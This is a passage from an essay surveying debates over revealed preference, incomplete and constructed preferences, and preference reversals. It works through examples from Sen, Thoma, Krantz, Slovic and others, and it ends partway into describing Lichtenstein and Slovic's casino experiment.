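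Suppose that refusing the spoonful has a utility of 0 for Sam, eating avocado 1 and eating wasabi −9, and let p be the probability she gives to its being avocado. If she maximises expected utility, she eats when p − 9(1 − p) is above 0, that is, when she is more than 90 per cent sure. Someone who loves wasabi would eat at any p. An observer who does not know how sure Sam was therefore cannot tell from her choice whether she loves wasabi or loathes it. If he knows that she was 95 per cent sure, he can infer that wasabi is less than nineteen times as bad for her as avocado is good.

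The theory of consumer demand avoids the problem by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying. That is why Afriat's test needs only prices and quantities.

Thoma accepts the point about Sam, so she lets economists use facts about the chooser's mind to describe the options. Sam chose what she took to be a spoonful of avocado, and her preference is a pattern in choices among options described in that way. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism. Economists can use people's beliefs to help settle what the options are, but they leave people's motives unspecified.

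An example from the philosopher Francesco Guala shows the drawback of Thoma's approach. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. On Thoma's approach, Tony chose from options that did not include Vesuvio, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants. That seems right, but as Hausman objects, it also means that the two men made different choices, and nobody could discover this by watching them walk in.

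Tony's beliefs are also hard to identify, because an observer who infers them from his behaviour has to rely on preferences not yet established. If Tony walks straight past Vesuvio, the observer has to assume that he would have liked to eat there before taking this as a sign that he thinks it is closed. Thoma could say that economists may take beliefs as given and leave it to others to explain how anyone knows them. This is a fair division of labour, but it weakens the claim that the choice-based view spares economists an uncertain inference, because they still have to infer what people believe.

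### Causes and patterns

The argument from causation starts from the fact that nothing causes itself. Economists often say that people chose something because they preferred it. If Eve's preference for lobster over steak is just her choosing lobster over steak, then saying she chose lobster because she preferred it means only that she chose it because she chose it.

Vredenburgh's *unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) answers the charge of circularity by rejecting the view of explanation behind it. On her account, we explain something by showing that it fits a pattern that covers many other things. Eve's choice of lobster tonight fits a pattern that also includes her choice of steak last Friday, when the lobster had run out. The explanation isn't circular, because the pattern covers more than tonight's choice.

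Other defenders want to keep the claim that preferences cause choices. On one influential theory, X causes Y if changing X would change Y when nothing else that affects Y by another route is changed. One choice can cause another in this sense, since a cook who had not chosen to turn on the gas would not have chosen to light it. So perhaps a preference can be a choice and still cause other choices.

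Beck tests this idea on the independence axiom, a condition in the standard theory of choice under risk. A woman chooses coffee over tea. She then chooses between two bets on a coin toss, one that gives her a coffee on heads and one that gives her a tea on heads, with nothing on tails. The axiom implies that if she prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers the coffee bet.

To test whether her first choice causes the second, we would have to change the first without changing whatever in her produced it. Suppose her hand slips and she picks up the tea. (Beck's own example is a lemonade vendor in a Marx Brothers film who keeps reaching for his hat and ending up with someone else's.) Presumably she would still bet on the coffee, since whatever made her reach for coffee is still there. The two choices agree because they have a common cause, and Beck thinks economists mean this cause when they use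 preferences to explain choices.

A choice-based economist might describe patterns of choice without trying to explain their causes. Guala's second story about the same two men shows that this would miss a difference in how they would respond to new information. Neither gives money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony believes that nobody else will give, and is sorry that there will be no fair. Vincent hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing even if everyone else did. If the organisers can persuade both men that others are giving, Tony will give but Vincent still won't.

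The choice-based view can express this difference, because Tony would give if he expected others to, and Vincent would not. Beck objects that the view cannot explain why Tony's regret is evidence of the difference, but he may be asking too much. Clarke's Coke economist was ready to use skin readings once they had proved to predict choices, and she could treat regret the same way, but she would first have to compare the regrets and later donations of many people. Someone who thinks of Tony's preference as a state of mind has a reason to take his regret seriously the first time he voices it.

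Mental preferences do not explain much about a single choice either. Thoma imagines asking a child why she swapped one picture card for another. If she says "because I preferred it", she has not explained the swap, since we wanted to know whether the new card completed a set, was prettier, or would help her in a later game. Thoma concludes that tastes for such features explain the choice, and that an economist can infer them from a pattern of choices without supposing that the child also has an overall preference between two fully described situations.

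Beck agrees that a preference explains little about a single choice, but says it is valuable for explaining large sets of choices. Saying that someone has a preference ordering means claiming that whatever goes on inside her can produce the whole set, which rules out many possible mechanisms. Take the woman who drinks coffee on quiet days and tea before important meetings. If an economist has seen her only on quiet days, a fixed preference for coffee fits every choice observed, but it is false as a claim about what drives her.

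That is a real advantage over a view that considers only actual choices. The advantage over Clarke's version is smaller, because that version counts what she would choose on days nobody has observed, and so also implies that she has no fixed preference for coffee.

### The last apple

Both arguments so far assume that a person's choices fit an ordering, and concern what that ordering describes. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, questions the test for whether they do, and calls the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". In his view, nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Taking an apple on one evening does not contradict leaving one on another in the way that one statement can contradict another.

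His example is the polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, set out her choices formally. When one apple remains in the basket she takes nothing, and when there are two she takes one:

C({nothing, apple 1}) = {nothing}

C({nothing, apple 1, apple 2}) = {apple 1}

These choices violate the weak axiom, as they did when the second fruit was an orange. They also violate a simpler condition, which Sen had named condition α and others call contraction consistency. It requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed. The guest was not going to eat apple 2, so under this condition removing it should not change her choice. No ranking of the three options fits both evenings, because apple 1 would have to rank both above and below taking nothing.

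Dietrich and List give a version in which the apples differ in size. The guest takes the medium apple when she is offered a large, a medium and a small one. She takes the small one when the large one is not on offer. At home she would take the biggest. Her choices are reasonable, and a host who knows about manners could predict all of them.

Choices can also be consistent without getting the chooser what she wants. Rubinstein and Salant's unlucky chooser, who reliably picks whatever makes her least happy, passes every test of consistency. Whether choices make sense as a way of getting what someone wants depends on both the choices and the wants. In a later essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) concludes that it is.

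Sen's other example returns to the argument from belief. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. Had he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. She doesn't want the cocaine, but adding it to the menu changes her choice between tea and staying at home, which again violates the weak axiom.

Bossert and Suzumura explain her behaviour with an ordering that never changes. She likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and lastly taking cocaine herself. When she is offered only tea, she thinks she will probably get her favourite. When she is offered cocaine too, she learns that she won't. Her beliefs change because the menu carries information, just as a diner may learn something about a restaurant's kitchen from an unusual dish.

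This need not trouble choice-based economists much. Calling a robot's choices inconsistent, in Rubinstein and Salant's sense, does not criticize the robot. Sen's examples count against economists who treat a violation of consistency as a sign of irrationality. For everyone else, the examples raise the question of what the options are.

### Who decides what the options are

Redescribing the options removes the guest's violation of consistency. She can rank taking an apple when another is left in the basket above taking nothing, and rank taking nothing above taking the last apple.

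But the same repair can remove any inconsistency. If we label every option with the whole menu it came from, no two menus share an option. The weak axiom compares only menus that share at least two, so no choice can conflict with another. The woman whose lunch choices formed a cycle now has six options, including "burrito when the alternative is pasta" and "burrito when the alternative is sushi", and her choices no longer form a cycle. Even someone who chose by tossing coins would satisfy the axiom. The resulting ordering is also useless for prediction, because every option on tomorrow's menu will be new.

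The choice-based view has a further difficulty. The guest can never choose at the table between the last apple and an apple with another left, because the same basket cannot offer both. A complete ordering must still rank the two. Someone who thinks preferences are states of mind can at least ask her which she prefers.

Everyone therefore needs some limit on redescription. Thoma's example of coffee and tea shows why it is hard to set one. To explain why she switched from one to the other, her flatmate has to mention the meeting. He can't say that she was indifferent between them, because he knows that on either day she would have gone to the trouble of finding the drink she wanted if he had mislaid it. To explain her choices on other mornings, he may also have to mention how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running low, how late she is, and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker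 in the house.

Thoma proposes two rules for describing options, which Beck quotes. Descriptions must fit what the chooser believes about her options, as long as her beliefs do not contradict one another. They must also include any feature she perceives if thinking it absent would sometimes change her choice. The description would therefore include the meeting but not the colour of the kitchen curtains, unless the colour would sway her. So what the chooser believes and how she would choose determine what her options are.

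Beck asks why the second rule should matter. The obvious reason a feature changes somebody's choice is that she cares about it. Roberto Fumagalli proposes that a feature belongs in the description only if the person's preferences track it, and Beck argues that Thoma's rule picks out the same features under another name. If so, the rule depends on the motives that were supposed to stay in the black box.

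The two rules may well agree about which features count, but that does not show that an analyst needs to know about motives to apply Thoma's rule. In principle he could vary one feature after another and watch what happens, though in practice he can't try them all. The flatmate thinks to check her diary rather than the curtains because he already knows that people get nervous before meetings.

Taken literally, Thoma's second rule also permits a great deal. Suppose a shopper buys the cheaper of two toasters, but buys the other whenever the shop adds a very expensive third. She sees the third toaster and it changes her choice, so the analyst can include it in the description, which makes her choices consistent, just like the polite guest's. The rule does require the analyst to keep his descriptions the same. If the expensive toaster counts this week, it must count next week, and her choices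 would be inconsistent if she switched between the other two while it was on the shelf.

Bossert and Suzumura keep the description of the apples unchanged and represent the norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the norm forbids people to take from it. For the guest, the list has one entry, which forbids taking apple 1 when the menu is apple 1 or nothing. A choice then reveals a preference only over the alternatives that the norm allowed. When she leaves the last apple, she has no other permissible option, so her choice does not reveal how she ranks the apple against taking nothing. When she takes one of two apples, she reveals that she likes it at least as much as taking nothing. Both choices fit a ranking in which the two apples are tied and taking nothing is below them.

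A record of choices can still fail this version of the test. If she takes one of two apples on Monday and nothing from a basket of three on Tuesday, the norm does not explain the difference, and no single ranking fits both choices. But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on which norms may go on the list. An analyst who wrote the list after seeing the choices could forbid everything the person did not choose, and any record would pass. The list has to come from a source other than the choices, such as what people in her society say about manners.

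Hausman thinks economists should describe options finely enough for the question at hand and treat the result as an approximation. He expects it to fail sometimes, as when the coffee drinker has a sore throat one quiet morning and makes tea despite the model's prediction. An observer sees only that she drank coffee one day and tea the next. Hausman therefore points out that such failures don't support the choice-based view, because observed choices are no more finely described than desires are.

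Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, agrees that such approximations are often fine. But she worries that the descriptions of options that make a person's choices consistent may not match how that person thinks about those options. An economist who insists that preferences are mental may then have to decide whether to fit the model to the person's behaviour or to their mind. Thoma would fit it to the behaviour first, then ask which mental states best explain the pattern.

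### Evidence from outside the choices

If we know what a person believed and which options count as the same, we can infer from her choice that she ranked what she took at least as high as anything else she thought she could have, unless she took it by accident. Defenders of the choice-based view have to grant that this inference depends on facts about her mind that the choice itself doesn't supply. But an economist who has those facts, and only wants to predict demand, can often do so without further psychology, and those who think preference is a state of mind have to accept this.

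It is sometimes easy to find out what someone believes. Sam will say that she thought the paste was avocado, and her expression after the first mouthful will support this. Someone could tell Tony that Vesuvio is open and see whether he turns round. This test still uses a choice, but it changes one of his beliefs without changing his tastes.

Motives are harder. Dietrich and List note that several explanations fit the guest's choices among apples of different sizes. She may be following a rule of politeness for its own sake, or she may want her hosts to think well of her. They argue that there can be a fact about which is right even if both explanations imply the same choices at the table, since the two would lead us to expect different answers if she told us honestly what moved her. They might also imply different choices elsewhere. A guest who only wants approval could take the largest apple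 once her hosts have left the room. Dietrich and List would admit evidence of both kinds, along with findings from psychology about how people in general behave. (A guest who is polite about apples may of course be polite about her reasons as well.)

Asking has a more basic limit, because people can answer a precise question even when they have no definite attitude. Thoma (2026) warns that a precise model of how someone chooses may likewise represent her as having a definite attitude where she has none. If asked to rank the last apple from a basket of one against an apple from a basket of two, the guest will probably answer. In her earlier paper, Thoma cites psychological research suggesting that when people state preferences between options described in any detail, they typically make them up on the spot.

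## Krantz's argument that there may be no ordering to measure

If the dinner guest makes up her ranking of the two apples only when asked, her earlier choices had no ranking to reveal. The psychologist David Krantz (1938–2023) thought people often lack such rankings because they want several things from the same decision. Economists who look for a complete preference ordering may then be trying to measure something that does not exist.

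Krantz, an expert on measurement, wrote *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) with Luce, Suppes and the psychologist Amos Tversky. The representational theory found its full expression in that book, according to *From Utility Measurement to the Representational Theory of Measurement*. Krantz also started out believing in utility. In a conference note, Krantz (2002) recalls assuming that people should obey axioms like those of the statistician Leonard Savage, who had derived the maximisation of expected utility from conditions on preferences, and that breaking them just showed human imperfection. He adds that, on this view, it is "a bit puzzling" that mankind survives at all.

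By 1991 Krantz was having doubts, which he expressed in *From Indices to Mappings*, an essay in honour of the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, quotes a passage from it suggesting that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized" when people choose. Krantz's reason was that people have many incommensurable goals, meaning that no common scale covers them all.

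### From many goals to a partial ordering

A utility function ranks every pair of options, including any that the person has not ranked herself. Krantz therefore argues that its numbers are justified only if her own ordering was already complete.

Whether a preference ordering is complete is a question of fact, like whether a balance gives consistent results. In an earlier paper, Krantz pointed out that only some of the regularities scientists discover lead to a new measure, and he advised scientists to look for simple laws first. Krantz and Kunreuther (2007), in *Goals and plans in decision making*, take the same attitude to preference. They trace the idea of weighing all pleasures and pains in one balance back to Plato, and call it "a fascinating scientific hypothesis" whose limits are worth finding.

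Economists once had a reason to expect a complete ordering, because they thought people sought pleasure and could compare any two options by the pleasure they expected from them. Mandler (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Utility as an Ordering Principle*, argues that later economists gave up this psychology but kept the ordering, without a new explanation of why people can always rank their options.

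The next step is that goals lack a common scale. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, imagine a university choosing between two applicants. The first has an h-index of 62, a measure of how much other researchers cite their work, and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university can tell who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown deny that there is a further scale, such as "academic quality", on which the first applicant's lead of 22 in research can be weighed against the second's lead of 3 in teaching.

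If all goals were like this, one option would rank above another only if it were at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Many pairs would then be unranked. Kemp and Grace, in *Can Ordinal Utility Exist?*, consider a diner who can rank restaurants by food and by cheapness but cannot trade one off against the other. She can rank only half of all pairs if the two qualities are unrelated, and fewer if good food tends to be expensive. By the same reasoning, she could rank a quarter of the pairs with three unrelated qualities, and fewer than one in 500 with ten.

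This goes too far, though. If research and teaching had no common scale, an applicant with an h-index of 62 would not rank above one with an h-index of 10 and a teaching rating a tenth of a point higher. Almost any university would hire the first. People evidently have some idea, if a vague one, of how to trade quite different goals against each other. Slovic's summary of Krantz is compatible with this, since Slovic says only that people lack "firm tradeoffs". Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove a negative, and base their case on the number of otherwise puzzling findings that make sense without a common scale. They would also have to show that a common scale applied with some error explains those findings less well.

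Krantz supports his argument with a comparison to voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions. The group must prefer X to Y if everyone in it does, its ranking of X and Y must depend only on how the members rank those two, and no single member may dictate the result. Krantz thinks a person with conflicting goals faces as hard a problem as a society with conflicting members.

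But Arrow's theorem applies only if nobody can compare how much the options matter to different members of a group. A person who can tell that living near her parents matters more to her than a shorter commute has this kind of information about her own goals. Arrow's theorem can't show that there is no universal scale of value, and Walasek and Brown say only that it limits individual rationality if there is none.

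Krantz and Kunreuther give the example of one person who has three goals and is choosing between three insurance plans. The table shows Krantz and Kunreuther's ratings of each plan on each goal, with 2 for excellent, 1 for OK and 0 for poor.

| Plan | Avoid a catastrophic loss | Avoid regret over a modest loss | Keep the premium low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

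If she compares two plans by counting the goals each serves better, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time by two goals to one. If she gives large differences extra weight, by cubing each difference before adding them up, every result is reversed. B beats A, for instance, because its lead of 2 on the premium counts as 8, while A's two leads of 1 count as 2 in total. If she adds up the scores, all three plans tie at 3. Each of these rules is defensible, and there may be no fact about which plan she prefers until she settles on a rule.

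The argument so far is descriptive, but Krantz also thought that people "do and should act as problem solvers, not maximizers". The "should" does not follow from the "do", because someone could lack a complete ordering and be worse off for it.

### Two jobs and a pay rise

Nadia has two job offers. Job A is at a laboratory in another city and pays £40,000, and job B is at a school near her parents. She has thought about them for weeks and cannot rank them. The laboratory then raises its offer to £41,000 (job A-plus). She prefers A-plus to A, but she still cannot rank A-plus against B.

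This isn't indifference, since the extra £1,000, like the bonus on the trip to Cork, would have settled the choice if the two jobs had been tied.

She may be unable to detect small differences in value, like the coffee drinker with her grains of sugar, but that alone may not explain why she can't choose between the jobs. Suppose she would notice a rise of £100 when comparing two versions of job A, yet no offer between £37,000 and £43,000 settles the choice between A and B. An inability to detect differences worth less than £100 would account for a range of about £200, not £6,000. To explain the whole range this way, one would have to say that she is much worse at detecting differences between jobs of different kinds, which is already close to what Krantz was saying.

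If she has to pick one job from each pair, she takes A-plus over A, and she might pick either job in each of the other two pairs. There are therefore four possible records of her choices.

| From A and B | From A-plus and B | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A | A-plus | A-plus, A, B |
| B | A-plus | A-plus, B, A |
| B | B | B, A-plus, A |
| A | B | none (a cycle) |

If she tosses a coin for each of the hard pairs, her choices fit a complete ordering three times out of four. Otherwise they form a cycle, which still doesn't show that her ordering is incomplete, since an observer could take it for a slip.

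Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute the common belief among economists that preferences revealed by choices must be complete. They show that choices can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness if the weak axiom is replaced by a weaker one. The idea is easiest to see if Nadia may name more than one job. Suppose she names every job on the menu to which she prefers no other:

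C({A, A-plus}) = {A-plus}

C({A, B}) = {A, B}

C({A-plus, B}) = {A-plus, B}

C({A, A-plus, B}) = {A-plus, B}

Someone indifferent between A and B would also name both from the second menu, but only A-plus from the third and fourth.

Nadia's answers violate the weak axiom, even the version that allows ties, because she names both A and B from the second menu but keeps B and drops A once A-plus is added. Yet all four answers come from one unchanging set of preferences.

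These choices satisfy a weaker condition. Under it, she must choose option X from a menu if, for every option Y she does choose from that menu, she has at some time chosen X when Y was available. She has chosen A when B was available but never when A-plus was, so she may leave A out.

One drawback is that participants lose nothing by naming every option, so a bored one might do it all the time. Experimenters can instead let people put off choosing. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose with people who could defer, and finds that some of those who could defer departed from the standard model only by deferring, while the choices they did make were consistent. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these people's behaviour better than standard rational choice did. In this model, a person chooses if one option on the menu is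 best and defers if none is. Nadia would defer over A and B. But she might also defer because she hopes to learn more about the school, and we could not tell from her deferral alone whether learning more would close the gap in her preferences.

### More than one utility function

No single utility function represents Nadia's preferences exactly. We could assign 3 to A-plus, 2 to A and 1 to B. Whenever she prefers one job to another, the preferred job would then have the higher number, but the numbers would also rank A above B, which she does not.

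Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of choice among gambles that parallels the standard one but does not assume people can compare every pair. He thought this assumption, called completeness, was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent a person's preferences with a set of utility functions rather than a single one. The person likes one gamble at least as much as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. They prove that, under a technical condition on the prizes, such a set exists for anyone who satisfies the other standard axioms, and that it is unique in a well-defined sense.

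Two functions are enough for Nadia. One, u, gives more weight to her work, and the other, v, to her family.

| Job | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A (£40,000) | 6 | 3 |
| A-plus (£41,000) | 7 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 |

Both functions put A-plus above A, but they rank B differently. Suppose every extra £1,000 at the laboratory adds 1 to both its numbers. At £43,000 the laboratory ties with the school on v and is well ahead on u, so she prefers the laboratory. At £37,000 the two jobs tie on u and the school is ahead on v, so she prefers the school. Between those salaries she has no preference, and the width of that range shows how unsettled her trade-off is. An economist could still measure this, but would need more than one number for each job.

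Several utility functions also fitted Omar's fruit purchases, but more data might have narrowed them down, whereas describing Nadia takes two functions no matter how much we know about her.

The two functions rank one option above another only when both give it the higher value. This ranking never forms a cycle, but it leaves some pairs unranked. The insurance buyer who counts goals instead favors the plan that does better on more of them, as in a majority vote. That method can rank every pair of plans, but the rankings may form a cycle.

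### Preferences formed while choosing

Nadia will probably take one of the jobs. On the constructed-preference view, she will form a preference while deciding, instead of acting on one she already had. Slovic introduces the view with a story about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had told in 1990. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. People might report their values with some bias, like the first umpire, as they might misread a thermometer. Or they might simply know their values, like the second, as they know the multiplication table. Slovic thinks the third umpire is closest to the truth about preferences.

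Slovic limits this view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, houses, surgical treatments and changes to the environment. A man who has had coffee every morning for thirty years may well already have a preference. For harder choices, he says, people may build one by going by whichever feature matters most, ignoring small differences, or thinking of new features that favour an option they were already leaning towards. His main evidence is that people often rank the same options differently when researchers ask in a different way.

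Kemp and Grace describe evidence about where rankings come from. With a colleague, they asked 26 people to rank 20 artistic photographs, shown one at a time and only once. Sixteen first graded the photographs or sorted them into categories, perhaps because they could not put two side by side. But in a second experiment, 40 people could judge the photographs however they liked, and half could see all 20 at once. Only two of the 40 produced a ranking, and 30 gave marks out of 10 or 20. Measurement theory derives numbers from an ordering, but most of these people started with numbers. Their marks may still have reflected a liking they already had, so the experiments do not show that they formed it while judging.

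Krantz and Kunreuther propose that people do not maximise utility but choose plans, which use resources such as money and time to achieve goals. A plan is less detailed than a strategy in game theory, which specifies a move for every situation that could arise. Someone who plans to buy insurance need not have decided how she will get to the agent's office.

Each goal has a value, and each plan has a weight for each goal, such as the probability of achieving it. One way to score a plan is to multiply each weight by the goal's value and add up the results. Krantz and Kunreuther do not commit to this rule, because they think people use different rules in different situations. They also think the situation affects which goals come to mind and how much each one matters.

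Their example is flight insurance. At the airport, $100,000 of cover for a single flight costs $5 to $10, so $500,000 would cost $25 to $50. A general policy costs about $12 a month and pays $500,000 for a death on any commercial flight, along with many other benefits. As a financial decision, the airport policy makes no sense. But it may calm a nervous passenger and let her show that she cares about her family. These goals are on her mind at the airport, so Krantz and Kunreuther expect that the same policy would sell much worse in a grocery shop.

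An economist could add peace of mind to the utility function, and Krantz and Kunreuther agree that this may work well enough if the goal is stable. The problem arises when the goal's value changes with the setting. They report that many people buy flood insurance after a flood and cancel it after a few dry years, although most say that neither the chance of another flood nor the damage it would do has changed much. The table uses three of Krantz and Kunreuther's goals and the probabilities they give for achieving each one.

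| Goal | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Feel that the decision was justified | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Avoid constant worry about floods | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid a catastrophic loss | 1 | 0.98 |

Suppose that just after a flood a homeowner gives the three goals values of 1, 5 and 50 (these values are invented). Insurance then scores 55.15 and going without scores 49.85, so she buys it. After five dry years she worries less and minds more about premiums that have brought her nothing, so the values become 5, 0.5 and 50. Insurance now scores 51.25 and going without scores 53.25, so she cancels. If avoiding a catastrophic loss were worth 200 to her, she would choose insurance both times, which matches their prediction about people who care a lot about catastrophic losses.

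The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any purchase after the event, because it lets goals, values and rules all change with the situation. Krantz and Kunreuther propose measuring the values separately, by asking people to judge how much each goal matters, and then testing which rule predicts their choices. But if people make up their preferences when asked, they may make up these judgements too. A defender of utility theory could also describe "insurance just after a flood" and "insurance after five dry years" as different options, which again raises the problem of how to limit redescription.

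Some of the article's evidence against utility theory counts only against one version of it. Krantz and Kunreuther consider a household whose utility is given by a standard formula that depends only on its total wealth. It would pay up to $1,585 a year to insure a $200,000 home against a one-in-400 chance of destruction, but less than $430 for a $100,000 home. Insurers often charge at least twice the expected loss, or $500 for the cheaper home, so the formula implies that the household should not insure it. Since people do buy such policies, the formula is wrong. They might still have a complete ordering that fits a different formula.

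Another of Krantz and Kunreuther's examples counts more directly against a stable ordering of financial outcomes. Many car owners, they say, would happily pay an extra $40 a year to lower their deductible from $500 to $100. The same people would refuse to pay $40 for a lottery ticket that wins $400 if their car suffers appreciable damage in a collision, although the ticket is worth at least as much. If so, these owners' preference depends on whether the contract is called insurance or a lottery. Krantz and Kunreuther offer this as a pattern readers will recognise, not as an experimental result.

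### Whether people ought to have an ordering

Many decision theorists would accept much of this as a description of how people choose and still say that people ought to maximise expected utility, since people's failure to follow a norm doesn't refute it. The 2025 blog post *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* complains about critics who cite violations of axioms such as transitivity as if decision theorists had never heard of them.

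Krantz had a different objection. Expected utility theory tells a person how to choose given her preferences, but he and Kunreuther argue that "the supposed preferences sometimes do not exist". They agree that working through a utility analysis can sometimes be an excellent way for Nadia to form preferences she lacks, but they deny that rationality always requires it.

The usual argument that it does is a version of the money pump. Suppose Nadia has accepted A-plus and a recruiter offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A-plus to B, so she agrees. He then offers to swap B for A. She doesn't prefer B to A either, so she agrees again. She now has the job she started with, for £1,000 a year less.

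The stamp collector with cyclic preferences wanted every trade she made. Nadia's preferences permit each swap but do not require it, so they do not force her into a loss. She can also protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. After trading A-plus for B, she would refuse A. To follow this rule she has to remember what she gave up, but she does not have to rank A against B.

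The rule makes her choices depend on her past. She would refuse to swap B for A after giving up A-plus, but might agree if B had been her first offer. An observer who didn't know about the earlier swap would think her inconsistent. The earlier swap matters, even though A-plus is no longer on offer and the other two jobs haven't changed, because she is choosing a whole series of swaps and can see that this one would leave her with A when she could have kept A-plus.

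Nadia could instead fill the gap by deciding that B is exactly as good as A at £42,500. A defender of utility theory can point out that she loses nothing by doing so, since she would not regard either job as the worse choice anywhere in that range. This shows that she may complete her ordering, but not that she was irrational before she did.

Cycles are harder to defend. The insurance buyer who counts goals would pay a little to swap B for A, a little more to swap A for C, and more again to swap C for B, because each trade is an improvement under her rule. She can avoid the loss by looking ahead, but only if she stops following the rule. When Krantz writes that "transitive ordering is not a norm", he rejects both the requirement that people rank everything and the requirement that their preferences contain no cycles. He has a good case against the first, but his case against the second is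 weaker, at least where someone can offer them repeated trades.

Slovic reports that experimenters have used money pumps to extract money from participants who chose one gamble but put a higher price on another. In later experiments the inconsistency disappeared after many repetitions with feedback and harsh penalties. This result doesn't show whether participants had a consistent ordering all along and learned to express it, or constructed one to avoid the penalties.

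The statistician Andrew Gelman admired the theory of goals and plans, but worried that it did not clearly separate describing decisions from giving advice. Regret particularly bothered him because people are bad at predicting how much they will regret something, and he would rather base decisions on outcomes that can be measured more reliably. If a man insures a cheap parcel because he expects to be upset if it gets lost, that explains why he bought the policy, but an adviser still has to decide whether to go along with it or talk him out of it.

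Krantz and Kunreuther offer a partial test. They would treat buying the flight insurance as a poor decision if the passenger regretted it after thinking about cheaper cover in a calmer setting. But if her wish for peace of mind is stable, buying the policy may be rational. Replying to Gelman, Krantz said that the norms he had in mind would be weaker than those of utility theory and would take the form of questions, such as whether someone had considered a particular aspect of the problem.

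Krantz says something similar in his 2002 note. Good decision analysts, he writes, spend their effort on identifying goals, options, trade-offs and uncertain events. He thinks this often makes the right choice obvious, and that where it doesn't, finer calculation is unlikely to help. For Nadia that might mean asking how often she would really see her parents. If she still couldn't rank the jobs after answering every such question, Krantz would have no further advice for her, and he would not regard that as a fault in his theory.

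### What Krantz thought psychologists could measure

Krantz nevertheless defended psychological measurement. In 2019 the journal *Theory & Psychology* published an article by Guenter Trendler arguing that psychologists had never established an interval or ratio scale by any method. According to *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, a post on Gelman's blog, Krantz and the psychologist Tom Wallsten wrote one of the two published comments. They thought most of the article was wrong, and replied that psychology has plenty of such scales.

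Trendler's main target was conjoint measurement, which derives scales for two attributes from the way people rank combinations of them. Suppose we find the pay rise that would just make up for lengthening a worker's commute from 20 minutes to 30. Starting from the higher salary, we then find the further rise that would make up for the same change in commute. If her preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, the two rises are equal steps in value to her, even if one is £800 and the other £1,100. Repeating the procedure produces an interval scale for pay.

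Krantz and Wallsten admitted that researchers had used the method much less than they had once hoped. They thought its main benefit was making hidden assumptions explicit, so that when a measurement fails, people can see which assumption was false. For Nadia, the false assumption would be completeness. No pay rise makes the laboratory exactly as good as the school to her, so the procedure could not begin with those two jobs, though it might work well for pay and commuting time.

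Their other reply was that Trendler had ignored measurement based on how often people choose one thing over another. In 1959 Luce had proposed a rule that gives every option a positive value and makes the odds of choosing one option over another equal to the ratio of their values. If someone chooses tea over coffee twice as often as the reverse, and coffee over cocoa three times as often as the reverse, she should choose tea over cocoa six times as often as the reverse. That prediction is testable, and if such predictions hold, the values form a ratio scale even though her individual choices vary.

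Suppose Nadia would choose A over B half the time, and A-plus over A 99 times in 100. Luce's rule then predicts that she will choose A-plus over B 99 times in 100 as well. If she is as torn as before and chooses A-plus over B only about half the time, the rule does not describe her choices. Other models of random choice could still fit, for example by letting the values of A and A-plus rise and fall together from one occasion to the next.

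## Whether different methods of asking agree

If people often lack a complete preference ordering, as Krantz argued, two ways of asking for one could easily give different answers. By contrast, Slovic notes that with proper instruments, comparing stones in pairs on a pan balance puts them in the same order as weighing each one alone on a sliding scale.

Offering someone a choice between two options is like comparing two objects on a pan balance, and asking what each option is worth to her is like weighing each object separately on a sliding scale. Procedure invariance requires both methods to rank the options in the same order. Economists rely on this whenever they write that someone prefers A to B without saying how they measured the preference.

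### Forty-four gamblers in Las Vegas

In 1968 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people choosing between gambles went mostly by the probabilities, while people naming prices for gambles went mostly by the amounts of money. This suggested that, for some pairs of gambles, someone would choose one but put a higher price on the other. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reported that people often did this.

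The first participants were students in a laboratory. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a repeat of the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer ran the game with a roulette wheel and a computer. Forty-four people finished, including seven casino dealers. They bought chips with their own money, chose between the bets in 20 pairs, and then priced all 40 bets one at a time.

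In one pair of bets, the safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet was worth nine chips on average.

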